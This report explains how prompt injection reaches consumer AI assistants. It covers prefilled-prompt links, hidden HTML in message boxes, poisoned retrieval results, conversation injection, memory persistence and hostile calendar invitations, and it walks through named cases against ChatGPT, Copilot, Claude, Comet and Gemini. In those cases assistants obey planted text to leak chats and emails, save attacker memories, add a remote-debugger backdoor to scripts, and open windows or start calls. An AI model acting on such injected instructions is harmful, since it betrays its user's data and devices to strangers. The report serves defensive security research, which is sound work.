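# Prompt injection through memory and retrieval features in consumer AI assistants

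## How an assistant builds its input, and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Someone other than the user or the vendor gets text into the model's input, and the model treats that text as an instruction. Consumer assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok open from links that already contain a prompt, fetch web pages and emails, and keep notes about the user from one chat to the next. An attacker can use any of these features to put text into the input that the user did not type and may never see.

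### What the model receives

Suppose a user gives ChatGPT the address of a blog post and types "summarise this page". The model gets far more than those three words. Its context window, meaning all the text it receives for one reply, holds material from several authors, roughly in this order:

| Part of the input | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Vendor instructions (the "system prompt"), with a list of available tools | The company that runs the assistant |
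| Saved memories, short notes about the user | The assistant, working from earlier chats |
| Earlier turns of the same chat | The user and the assistant, plus anyone whose text either of them copied in |
| The new message, "summarise this page" | Normally the user |
| The text of the page | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment there |

*HackedGPT*, a November 2025 report by the security company Tenable, describes the top of this list for ChatGPT. The system prompt lists a memory tool and a web tool, and ChatGPT appends the user's saved memories to that prompt. The memories therefore accompany every question, even when they are irrelevant to it. Some contain private facts, and others contain style preferences. For example, one of the Tenable testers' memories was a request for emojis in replies.

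The page comes last because software fetches it only after the model writes a tool call, a message that names a program and the input to give it. OpenAI's guide to "harmony", the message format for its open gpt-oss models, illustrates the sequence with a question about the weather. The model writes the call and stops. Ordinary software outside the model then runs the weather function, adds the result to the end of the transcript as a new message, and starts the model again on the whole transcript. A page summary in this format works the same way, so the stranger's text arrives after the user's request and just before the answer. The guide documents gpt-oss, not ChatGPT, and other products may use another order. For instance, an assistant in a browser sidebar could send the open page along with the question.

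Tenable's researchers concluded from their experiments that ChatGPT uses a second model, SearchGPT, to open web pages, and that this model receives neither the user's memories nor the chat. Only SearchGPT's output returns to the main model. In theory, this keeps a hostile page away from the user's memories and chat.

### Why role labels do not form a boundary

By the time the model runs, all of this text has become one sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. The software marks who supplied each part. In the harmony format, each message begins with reserved tokens that state its role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). OpenAI trains its models to give these roles different weight. The Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions from OpenAI above those from developers, and developers'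 instructions above users'. It gives tool output, file attachments and quoted text no authority by default. A model that followed these rules perfectly would treat an order in a web page only as information about the page. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, restates this chain of command.

OpenAI concedes in its 2025 Model Spec that its production models fall short of this rule. The rule also has a deliberate exception. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually wants it to follow the instructions in the project's README file, so the Model Spec lets users delegate authority to such files, even implicitly. The model then has to use "context, common sense, and careful judgment" to decide which instructions in a file the user would want followed, and an attacker can write text to influence that decision.

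In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that everything ends up joined together, and that models cannot reliably judge how much an instruction should count by where it came from. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison does harm. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains that databases can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from interpreting a customer's entry as a command, whatever the customer types. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it only predicts the next token. David C instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a component with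 privileges that someone without them can get to act on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models *inherently* confusable and advises designers to limit what a successful attack can reach.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much role labels count inside four open models and found that the style of the text outweighed the label. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the labels of each role, then trained a simple classifier to recognise from the model's internal activity which label surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on that activity. They then took messages that real users had written to chatbots and relabelled them as tool output. The classifier gave "user" an average probability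 of 76 to 88%, depending on the model, and "tool" never more than 20%, although it would have reported tool text almost every time if the labels had determined the result.

The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the researchers kept the malicious command fixed and varied the wording around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

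Current models can still resist some injected commands. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, a standard injected command worked in 0 to 2% of runs on every model except one, where it worked in 26%. They attribute this resistance to training on familiar attack patterns, which would explain why less familiar wording gets through. This explanation is plausible, but they measured only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Their method also requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for the models behind most consumer assistants.

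### Direct and indirect injection

When the user is the victim, a prompt injection is *direct* if the assistant receives an outsider's text as the user's own message. This can happen when the user opens a link with a prefilled prompt, or pastes text from a website without reading all of it. The injection is *indirect* if the text is in content that the assistant reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. Many security writers instead use "direct" for a user's own attack on the model to get forbidden material out of it. Willison calls that jailbreaking and keeps it separate from prompt injection, which is useful here because the user of a consumer assistant is the one who may be harmed.

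Direct injection works even on a model that respects every label, because the injected text is labeled as the user's and the chain of command gives the user's words authority. In one example from the Model Spec, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. OpenAI wants the assistant to write the summary, mention the odd line and ask whether the user meant it. To do this, the model has to notice from the content alone that the user probably did not write that line.

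In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection and gave it its first systematic treatment in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, most work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper classified the delivery routes (pages that a search will turn up, emails sent to the target, text that users paste in themselves) and the possible harms, including theft, fraud, malware, false summaries and denial of service.

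Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 chatbot of the time, using a feature of the Edge browser that let the chatbot read the page on screen. They put their instructions in a part of the page that visitors do not see. In one session the chatbot drew a supposed journalist into conversation, obtained his name, and offered him a link that ended with the name spelled backwards. Bing Chat blocked some requests when a user typed them but accepted the same requests when they came from a page. The researchers also built a small GPT-4 application that could store notes, and showed that an injected instruction took effect again after a reset, once the model read its notes. They reported demonstrations but no success rates. The products have changed since, and the paper's categories of attack remain more useful than its specific prompts.

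Security researchers also classify attacks by how much the victim has to do. A *one-click* attack requires the victim to open one link. A *zero-click* attack requires only ordinary use, which for an assistant may still mean asking a question. Tenable demonstrated both on ChatGPT. In the one-click attack, the link contained a prompt that ChatGPT submitted automatically. In the zero-click attack, the researchers set up a website on a niche subject, waited for ChatGPT's search to index it, and asked an innocent question that the site was relevant to.

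### What a theft of data requires

An attacker can steal data through an injected instruction only if the assistant can both access the data and send it out. Willison names three conditions, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that when one product combines all three, an attacker can "easily" turn it against its user. The conditions are the same regardless of the model or the attacker's persistence, but how easy the attack is now depends on both, given the low success rates of standard commands in the test by Ye and colleagues.

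Ordinary features supply each of them:

- **Private data** comes from saved memories, past chats, uploaded files and connectors. A connector is an authorised link between the assistant and another account, such as Gmail or a cloud drive.
- **Untrusted content** comes from web pages, from incoming email and shared files that a connector opens to the assistant, and from links with a prefilled prompt.
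- **The way out** can be almost anything that contacts another computer. Exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it, does not need a "send" command. Willison counts loading an image, or showing a link for the user to click, because a web address can carry data inside it.

One feature can cover the whole list. An assistant that can read and send email has access to a private inbox that any stranger can write to, and it can email the contents back to that stranger.

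The security firm Oasis Security found an attack on Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in which three separate features, each with a legitimate purpose, together met the conditions. According to Hackread's *“Claudy Day” Flaws Allow Data Theft via Fake Claude AI Ads, Report*, a link opened a new chat with a harmless word such as "Summarize" in the text box, along with hidden instructions. Those instructions could direct Claude to search old chats for details of the user's health or finances, then upload a summary through Anthropic's file service to an account the attacker controlled. Anthropic has since fixed the injection flaw.

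### Four stages of an attack

The three conditions describe what a product must have for a theft to be possible. The attack itself can be divided into four stages. In *entry*, the outsider's text arrives in the context window. In *execution*, the model acts on that text by changing its answer, making a tool call or writing a memory. In *storage*, the assistant saves the text, or something derived from it, where later chats will load it. In *exit*, private data reaches an outsider.

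Every successful attack needs entry and execution. Storage and exit are optional, as these cases show:

| Attack | Entry | Storage | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable's comment attack on ChatGPT | A comment under a blog post | None | Image requests that carry private data |
| Tenable's search attack on ChatGPT | A website that ChatGPT's search finds | None | None; the attacker shapes the answer |
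| Tenable's memory attack on ChatGPT | Any of Tenable's routes | A saved memory that calls for a leak in every reply | Web requests that carry private data, in every later chat |
| Oasis Security's attack on Claude | A link with hidden instructions | None | A file upload to the attacker's account |
| A planted recommendation | A link or a web page | A saved memory that favours one company | None |

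The comment attack begins as in the opening example, with a user asking for a summary of a blog post. SearchGPT reads the post and follows the instruction in the hostile comment. It has no private data to reveal, so the comment makes it end its summary with another instruction, which a display fault on the ChatGPT website hides from the user. When the user sends a follow-up message, the main model, which does have the memories, processes the whole conversation, including the summary, and follows that instruction. The isolation between the two models fails because text passes from one to the other, and the anonymous commenter's words then appear in the transcript as the assistant's own. The Model Spec gives assistant messages no authority either, but ChatGPT acted on them anyway. Tenable did most of this work on GPT-4o and confirmed that several of its attacks still worked on GPT-5.

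Storage lets an attack outlast the chat in which it began. In Tenable's memory attack, the victim can close the tab, never visit the page again, and still lose data in every later conversation. A planted recommendation lasts in the same way but takes nothing from the user's account. Greshake and colleagues had already listed undisclosed advertising as a possible result of an injected instruction. Such advertising only has to appear in the assistant's answer, so blocking every route by which data can leave would stop the thefts in the table but not the recommendation.

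## Links that open an assistant with a prompt already written

A *deep link* is a web link that opens an app or site in a particular state. ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, Perplexity and Grok all accept deep links that open a new chat with a prompt already filled in. The prompt sits near the end of the link in a *prompt parameter*, usually named `q`. Anyone can write such a link, and if the prompt runs, the model receives it as the user's own message.

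### Why vendors offer prompt parameters

Prompt parameters save typing. Browsers let people add their own search engine by saving a web address with a placeholder for the query. Hunner (2024), a Python teacher, found that ChatGPT and Claude accepted questions in this form, so he could start a chat from the browser's address bar by typing a short prefix and his question. Members of OpenAI's forum had asked for such a link in *URL query param to open chat with initial message*. They later found that ChatGPT supported it, and one of them used it on a small website. Publishers also put these links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open the reader's assistant with a request to summarise the page.

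Microsoft studied such buttons because some of them also told the assistant to remember the publisher as a trusted source. Its researchers list the usual forms of the links, where `<prompt>` stands for the text:

| Assistant | Link pattern |
|---|---|
| Copilot | `copilot.microsoft.com/?q=<prompt>` |
| ChatGPT | `chatgpt.com/?q=<prompt>` or `chat.openai.com/?q=<prompt>` |
| Claude | `claude.ai/new?q=<prompt>` |
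| Perplexity | `perplexity.ai/search?q=<prompt>` |
| Grok | `grok.com/?q=<prompt>` |

Gemini is not on the list. A user of Google's developer forum reports, in *Set prompt to aistudio via url query parameter*, that Chrome passes an address-bar prompt to Gemini in a request header, a line of data the browser sends when it requests a page. A link on someone else's website cannot add such a header, so outsiders cannot use a link to supply a prompt this way. The post covers only this feature, so other parts of Gemini might still accept a prompt from a link.

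### From the click to the reply

An attack through a prompt link goes through these steps:

1. The victim clicks the link in an email, a chat message, a web page or an advertisement. The address begins with the vendor's real domain, so checking the domain reveals nothing wrong.
2. The browser opens the site and attaches the cookies that identify the victim's account. The victim is already signed in, so the site does not ask for a password.
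3. The site reads the parameter and converts its codes for spaces and punctuation back into normal text.
4. The text fills the message box. It then waits for the user to press send, or the page sends it immediately.
5. The model receives the text as a user message, along with the victim's memories. It can use the same tools and connectors as it could for a typed question.

This is direct injection, so role labels offer no protection at the last step. Closing the tab may not help either. In Varonis's tests of Copilot, described below, a prompt kept running after the victim closed the page.

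Products differ at the fourth step. With *auto-submit*, the prompt runs when the page loads. With a fully visible prefill, the user can read the prompt and decide whether to send it. A prefill can also wait for the user but show only part of the text. No vendor intends this, but it happened in Claude. Microsoft's article describes these links both as filling the box and as running automatically, probably because products differ and vendors keep changing them.

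### Auto-submit and cross-site request forgery

Web developers faced the problem behind auto-submit long before chatbots. In *cross-site request forgery*, a hostile page makes the victim's browser send a request to another site where the victim is signed in. The browser attaches the victim's cookies, so the other site carries out the request as if the victim had made it. W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025), a draft web standard, describes a bank with an address that transfers money when a browser requests it. An attacker could set that address as the source of an image on an unrelated page, and each visitor's browser would request it while trying to load the image.

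Like a forged request to a bank, an auto-submit link uses the victim's signed-in browser to make a request the victim did not intend. The browser is a confused deputy in David C's sense, and the model then becomes one too. A forged bank request can perform only the action at its address, but an attacker can use a prompt to request anything the assistant can do. The attacker also cannot normally read the bank's response, because browsers stop one site from reading another's pages. With a prompt, the attacker can get around this by instructing the assistant to send them what it finds.

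A bank can easily defend itself by refusing any request to move money that comes from another site. A vendor that offers prompt links wants other sites to link to its assistant, so it cannot refuse all requests from other sites without removing the feature, but it can accept the text without running it.

### ChatGPT and the Sec-Fetch-Site header

ChatGPT ran the prompt in such a link when the user clicked it. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) documents this flaw, which the company used in its one-click attack and reported to OpenAI in April 2025. Other parameters in the link could set the model and turn on web search. In Tenable's example, the prompt changed how ChatGPT answered and told it to save the change to memory, so a single click could affect later chats too. Tenable also describes a more discreet version, in which the link only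 asks for a summary of a website and the website contains the real instructions.

OpenAI's first fix did not end the problem. In July 2025 it told Tenable that it had added protections against auto-submit based on Sec-Fetch-Site, a request header that browsers fill in themselves. The header shows the server where a request came from, using one of four values:

| Value | What started the request |
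|---|---|
| `same-origin` | A page at the same web origin, such as another page of the assistant's own site |
| `same-site` | A page elsewhere under the same registered domain, such as a subdomain |
| `cross-site` | A page on another site |
| `none` | The user, for example by typing the address or opening a bookmark |

A hostile page cannot forge the `Sec-Fetch-Site` value, because browsers do not let a page's scripts change headers whose names begin with "Sec-". Redirects do not hide a link's origin either. W3C explains that if a link on one site redirects through a second site and back to the first, the browser still sends `cross-site`.

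Tenable does not give the exact rule that OpenAI adopted. A natural choice would be to run the prompt when the value is `none` and leave it in the box when the value is `cross-site`. This would stop a link on a hostile page from running a prompt while keeping the address-bar shortcut. The guess fits a report from one user, Thomas Lunsford, who wrote on 19 November 2025 that his address-bar shortcut for ChatGPT still worked. He was replying to Jeloudev (2025) in *Copilot Web App*, a Microsoft support forum thread.

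Such a rule would have a gap, because browsers also send `none` for many links that the user did not type. Firefox 90 marked links opened from other programs as `cross-site`. In 2021 a user reported this as a bug (smonsarr.junk, in *Firefox 90 opens urls from third-party apps with Sec-Fetch-Site*), because Chromium, the software Chrome is built on, sent `none` for the same links. Mozilla changed Firefox 92 to match Chromium. One participant had objected that clicking a link in a chat app is no different from clicking the same link in the chat's web version. The objection is strong for prompt links, because under this rule a hostile link in a desktop email program would still run its prompt. Tenable's advisory does not indicate whether OpenAI allowed for this case.

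OpenAI later appears to have dropped auto-submit for typed addresses as well. In a post on its forum, *It's Dead Jim*, a user complains that a link that used to run a search now only fills in the prompt box. The example link names a GPT-5 model, so the post dates from August 2025 or later. On 31 January 2026, eeriemyxi (2026), in *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query*, described the same behaviour, attributed it to security, and offered a browser script that turns auto-submit back on. Both accounts come from users rather than OpenAI, but they agree on what ChatGPT did.

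### CometJacking

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in assistant that users can connect to Gmail and Google Calendar. In August 2025, the security company LayerX told Perplexity about an attack on Comet called CometJacking. When a user opened a crafted link, Comet treated parts of the link as instructions to the assistant. The page itself needed no hostile text, and a redirect could open the link without a deliberate click.

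CometJacking gave the attacker some control over where the assistant looked for information as well as what it was asked to do. The link included a second parameter, `collection`. In LayerX's tests, setting it to any value that Perplexity did not recognise made the assistant read the user's memory instead of searching the web. LayerX used such links to make Comet copy messages from a connected email account and invitations from a calendar, then send them to LayerX's server.

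LayerX ran these demonstrations itself and gives no success rate. Perplexity replied that it saw no security impact. However, Olejnik, an independent researcher, also found that clicking a crafted link had the same effect on Comet's assistant as typing the link's instruction.

### Whether Microsoft changed Copilot's parameter

The data-security company Varonis has published two accounts of Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, that appear to contradict each other. *Reprompt* (January 2026) reports that a prompt in `q` runs at once, as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. *CoSnitch* (August 2026) reports that `q` alone only fills the box, and the user still has to press Enter.

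Both accounts can be right, because Copilot changed between the two investigations. Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025, according to The Next Web, and reported CoSnitch in December. On 7 November, Jeloudev complained that Copilot no longer passed the text of `q` into the chat. A search typed into the browser had previously gone straight into a Copilot conversation, but Copilot now displayed the query at the top of the page, left the chat box empty and required another click. Lunsford had also lost the shortcut.

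Microsoft had therefore stopped `q` from running by early November 2025, at least for some users. The change may have been a response to Varonis's first report, about three months earlier, but an unrelated redesign of the page would have looked the same to users. Jeloudev asked whether the change was intentional, and no one from the Copilot team answered him in the thread. The forum's automated assistant called it an apparent regression, meaning an accidental fault, but said it did not know the cause.

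The accounts also differ on the box, which Jeloudev found empty and Varonis describes as filled. Microsoft may have changed the page again or shown different versions to different users. Microsoft did not patch Reprompt until January 2026, so the change Jeloudev noticed was probably not its whole response, and may not have been part of it.

An undocumented second parameter, combined with `q`, still made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded. The prompt then had access to Copilot's memory and any connected accounts, as in an ordinary chat. Microsoft closed this route in August 2026.

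Varonis's researchers learned about the second parameter from Copilot. They asked it why a prompt could not run without the user, then followed up on the technical reasons it gave for each refusal. In one refusal, Copilot named the parameter and listed the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. The researchers built the link anyway, and it worked. Copilot also described how the parameter used to behave, but this is weak evidence about Microsoft's changes, because Copilot was wrong that the parameter had been disabled. Varonis does not explain how the model had this information.

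### The same parameter in Claude's desktop app

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for computers, registers with the operating system as the program that opens links beginning with `claude://`, much as an email program does for `mailto:` links. Oasis Security's *PromptFiction*, a report from July 2026, shows that such a link opened the app and immediately sent the prompt in its `q` parameter. On Claude's website, the same parameter only filled in the prompt box. Checking the Sec-Fetch-Site header could not have stopped the app from sending the prompt, because the operating system hands the link directly to the app and no browser request to Claude's website is made that could carry the header.

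The prompt appeared in the chat after the app sent it, but Claude Desktop shows only the first lines of a long message until the user clicks "show more". Oasis Security therefore began its prompt with a harmless request for a picture made of text characters and put the hostile instructions below the visible lines, so a victim would see only the request and a drawing.

On a standard installation, the hidden instructions could make Claude copy earlier conversations to the attacker's Anthropic account. Oasis Security went further with Anthropic's Filesystem Server, an extension that lets Claude read and write files on the user's computer. Depending on the settings, the user may have to approve each change to a file, and an unexpected request could give the attack away. The researchers avoided this by having the prompt ask for no changes at first:

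1. The prompt tells Claude that every program it writes in the session should connect to a "remote debugger", a tool for inspecting a running program from another computer. The address belongs to the attacker. For now, Claude only has to print the picture.
2. Later in the same session, the user asks Claude to write a script for some purpose of their own.
3. Claude writes the script and adds the connection at the top. If the app asks for permission to save the file, the user expects the request and approves it.
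4. When the user runs the script, it connects to the attacker, who can use the debugger to run code on the computer.

Oasis Security shows a script that Claude wrote containing the extra lines, with a dummy address in place of the attacker's. This is good evidence for the first three steps. The last step follows from what a remote debugger can do, but the report does not show anyone taking over a computer this way.

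Another researcher had independently reported the auto-submit flaw to Anthropic. Since version 1.1.2321, Claude Desktop fills in the prompt and waits for the user to send it, as the website does.

### Whether pressing send is enough

In ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude Desktop, a link can now fill the prompt box, but the user has to press send. This protects users only if they know what they are sending. In March 2026, the attack on Claude described in the previous section, which Oasis Security called Claudy Day, showed that they might not. It worked on Claude's website, where a prompt in `q` had never run without the user pressing send.

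In *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, Luz (2026) traces the fault to the message box, which hid certain HTML tags, the codes that format a web page, and any words inside them. When the user pressed Enter, Claude received the hidden text along with the rest. In a harmless demonstration, the box showed a request to summarise the news, but the full prompt first asked for ten jokes about horses. In a real attack, instructions to steal data would replace the request for jokes.

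The full prompt appeared in the chat after the user sent it, so an attentive user would notice that something was wrong, but by then Claude might already have uploaded the data. Luz, who leads research at Oasis Security, reports that the data-theft prompt worked "consistently", but does not say how many times he ran it.

He also found a way to deliver the link to people who were looking for Claude. Anthropic's claude.com domain had an *open redirect*, a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the link specifies. An attacker could buy a Google ad that displayed claude.com and linked to this page. The ad would meet Google's requirement that the displayed address match the link's domain, but clicking it would open the prefilled chat. Google's advertising tools would also let the attacker aim the ad at particular email addresses. The victim would search for Claude and arrive at the real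 site, with no suspicious message along the way.

The attack required more than the "one click" in the report's title, because the victim also had to press Enter on a prompt they had not written. Someone who opened Claude with a question in mind might well have replaced the suggested text with it. Nobody has measured how many people would have sent the prompt.

If the box displays every character, as it should since Anthropic's fix, the user has a chance to notice a hostile instruction, but a visible prompt can still be misleading. Tenable's discreet link contains only a request to summarise a website, so the prompt does not reveal what the website says. In Reprompt, a similar attack, the first prompt got Copilot to contact the attacker's server, which then supplied further instructions one at a time. Varonis points out that nobody could tell from the starting prompt what data the attacker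 would take. It still advises users to read a prefilled prompt before running it, which would do little against Reprompt but would help against cruder attacks.

A long prompt can also help the attacker, because some of it may run past the visible part of the message box, as the prompt in *PromptFiction* did. Oasis Security does not say whether it tested the repaired app for this. People who click a "Summarize with AI" button have even less reason to read the prompt closely, since they expect someone else to have written it and they want to send it.

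Requiring the user to press send is not enough, but it is still worth doing. It stops attacks that run as soon as a page loads, and it forces the attacker to write something that a user might agree to send. Luz proposes two additions: removing HTML from any text that arrives in a link, and asking for the user's approval before the assistant uses tools in response to the first message of a chat. The approval step would have interrupted Claudy Day just before Claude searched the victim's old conversations. It would have done less against the delayed instruction in *PromptFiction*, where the user approved the change to the file because they had asked for the script.

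Varonis recommends that vendors treat text from a link as untrusted for as long as the assistant is acting on it, including through repeated and follow-up requests. The assistant would need to keep track of where the text came from after the user presses send. In the attacks described here, the model received the linked text as an ordinary user message.

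## Instructions hidden in retrieved pages, emails and files

When an assistant retrieves a page, an email or a file, it adds the text to the context window, usually without showing the user what it added. This text bypasses the message box, where the user has some chance of seeing a prompt that arrives in a link. An attacker has to put text where the assistant will look and word it so that the model acts on it.

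### From a question to the context window

Suppose a user has connected their email to an assistant and asks how to claim travel expenses. Products differ in the details, but the text that answers the question usually reaches the model in five steps:

1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries. ChatGPT may send several and change the wording to get better results, as Tenable found.
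2. A search program compares each query with an index, a catalogue of the available texts. Some indexes match words. Others match *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so a question about expenses can find an email that mentions only reimbursement.
3. The program ranks the matches and keeps the first few.
4. Other software extracts the text from each page or file and drops most of the formatting. It often keeps text that a person looking at the page would not see. With stored files, this step usually comes before the search, because the index needs the extracted text.
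5. The software inserts the text into the context window, and the model writes its answer.

When ChatGPT searches the web, it first receives a list of sites with a short snippet from each, and it answers from the snippets if they contain enough information. Otherwise, it may open some of the sites through SearchGPT, the separate browsing model. Some assistants repeat this process when the first results are poor. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, each further search is another chance for the model to encounter injected text.

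### How a planted text gets into the top results

Embedding search commonly scores documents by *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely a document's embedding points in the same direction as the query's:

`cosine(q,d) = q·d / (|q||d|)`

Here q is the query's embedding and d is the document's. To get q·d, the program multiplies each number in q by the number in the same position in d and adds the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of q's squared numbers. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

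In an invented example, each embedding has only three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns travel, money and computer files. The question about travel expenses has the embedding (1, 1, 0), and the assistant reads the top three results.

| Text in the mailbox | Travel | Money | Files | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses policy | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Email about a rail refund | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
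| Hotel booking | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Planted instruction, on its own | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Planted instruction, with words about travel costs added | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.90 |

Without the added words, the planted instruction ranks below all three genuine texts and never reaches the model. With them, it scores (1×3 + 1×3 + 0×2) / (√2 × √22), or about 0.90, which puts it in third place and pushes out the hotel booking. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the individual numbers don't have readable meanings as they do here.

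### Reaching the model and changing what it does

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) named the two conditions that a planted text must meet. The search must select the text for the attacker's chosen question (the *retrieval condition*), and the text must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the *generation condition*). The researchers put the question itself in each planted text so that the search would select it, and added a short false statement to mislead the model. They placed five such texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97 of the 100 questions tested.

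They also tried texts that met only one condition, or met both less well:

| Planted text | Share of planted texts that the search selected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A text optimised only to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| A command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false statement | 96% | 97% |

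The test favoured the attacker because the system read five passages per question and the researchers had planted five, so nearly everything it read came from them. Their best attack used false facts rather than commands. Only the command in the fourth row is prompt injection in the sense used here, and it worked less often, perhaps partly because the search selected it less often.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) let the attacker plant one text per question and tested 100 questions on each of 11 public document collections. A plain malicious instruction never reached the top five search results. The researchers then wrote a program to find a short run of words to put in front of the instruction. It generated thousands of random candidates, scored each with the cosine formula, and favoured words from the best ones in the next round. In most collections,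 ten tokens or fewer got the instruction into the top five almost every time. Finding them cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding model. The attack failed most often where many genuine documents already matched the question closely.

Whether the model followed the instructions was far less predictable. The researchers built an email assistant on GPT-4o, gave it a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, and planted one malicious email for each of ten questions. With their most effective wording, the assistant retrieved the email at least 98% of the time. It followed an instruction to send a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 98% of runs, but an instruction to run a malicious program in only 2%. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current assistants, but they show that a retrieval rate can be a misleading measure of danger.

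The near-perfect retrieval also depends on the attacker knowing which embedding model the search uses. Words optimised for one small open model got the planted text into the top five results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. The researchers did not test systems that combine embeddings with word matching, or that use a second model to reorder the results.

Consumer web search is even harder to assess because companies keep their ranking methods secret. ChatGPT uses a proprietary search engine, and Tenable could establish only that Bing appears to do part of the indexing and OpenAI's own crawler appears to do the rest. Outsiders cannot calculate a page's score in advance, so they have to publish the page and see whether ChatGPT finds it.

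### Tenable's tests of browsing and search

Tenable used this method in its search attack on ChatGPT. Its attack through a blog comment was simpler because the user supplies the page's address, so the page does not have to rank in search results. An attacker could post the same comment on many popular blogs and news sites and wait for someone to ask ChatGPT to summarize one of the pages.

In the most basic version, the comment makes SearchGPT end its summary with a link to a malicious site. This attack uses no private data, so keeping SearchGPT away from the user's memories doesn't prevent it. The user still has to click, but a link in ChatGPT's summary looks more trustworthy than the same link in a stranger's comment. Tenable also had to get the link past ChatGPT's link check, and did so by exploiting a flaw in how the check handled Bing addresses.

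One of the websites in the search attack was about Tenable's own team, under the name "LLM Ninjas". Bing was unlikely to index a page that contained only an injected prompt, so Tenable programmed the site to recognise SearchGPT by its request headers and serve the prompt only to SearchGPT. When a user asked ChatGPT about the LLM Ninjas, it cited the site and gave the answer Tenable had planted. Anyone who opened the cited page in a browser to check the answer would have seen a harmless version.

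Tenable suggests that attackers could use the method to target people interested in particular topics or political trends. The test is weaker evidence for that, because Tenable chose both the name and the question, and hardly any other page could have competed for "LLM Ninjas". A planted page about an election would have to outrank thousands of genuine ones. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, attacks failed most often because of this kind of competition.

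Tenable reached private data by making SearchGPT end its answer with an instruction for the main model, a technique it calls *conversation injection*. ChatGPT sometimes passes SearchGPT's answer to the user unchanged, so Tenable hid the instruction by exploiting a fault in how the website displayed *code blocks*, the boxes in which ChatGPT shows program code. The website did not display anything after the first word on the line that opens a block. Conversation injection could also get ChatGPT to save a memory.

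OpenAI has patched some of the flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features*.

### Why partial isolation fails

SearchGPT had to send its results to the main model in ordinary sentences, which can contain instructions as well as facts. Keeping private data from the browsing model can protect that data only if the main model does not act on what the browsing model writes.

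Splitting the work between models can even make an attack more effective. Chang and colleagues repeated their email test with a team of GPT-4o agents, in which one agent searched the mailbox and another ran code. The malicious program stole private files in 80% of runs, up from 2%. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code treated the program as a request from another agent because it never saw the original email. They had also reworded the malicious email for the team, so splitting the work may not explain the whole increase.

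Google's Gemini had a similar design when Nassi, Cohen and Yair tested it for *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025). A main model planned the work and assigned tasks to separate agents for Google Calendar, Gmail, smart-home devices and other services. Each agent kept its context private and returned only its output, and no agent could start another. These rules should have stopped a hostile calendar entry from reaching the smart-home agent. The researchers got around them by having the calendar agent return the hostile text in its output. The main model read that text and later started the smart-home agent itself.

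### Calendar invitations that Gemini reads

An attacker who plants text on a website has to wait for a victim to come across it, but one who sends a calendar invitation can choose the victim and needs only the victim's email address. Google Calendar has a setting to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and his co-authors, from two Israeli universities and the security company SafeBreach, expect most people never change the default.

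Their attack on smart-home devices works like this:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in the title.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent fetches the titles and passes them all to the main model.
3. The hostile title tells Gemini to do nothing yet and to wait for a common word such as "thanks".
4. The user reads the list of events and thanks Gemini.
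5. Gemini calls the smart-home agent, which opens the windows.

By changing the title, the researchers also made Gemini turn on a boiler, delete a calendar event and recommend an investment. On Android phones, where Gemini could open other apps, it started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user and opened a web address that contained the names of the user's meetings. Instructions in the subject line of a hostile email also worked. When the user asked about their emails and then thanked Gemini, the phone's browser sent the subject of another email to the researchers' server. In each case the user did only what they would normally do, so these were zero-click attacks in the sense used here.

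The researchers ran the attacks on their own accounts in the real product and recorded them on video. They do not report how often each attack worked. Their headline figure, that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, is based on scores they assigned for expected harm and ease of attack. They count 14 scenarios, but they rely on an earlier researcher's demonstration for one and describe another, a worm that spreads by email, as something attackers could build.

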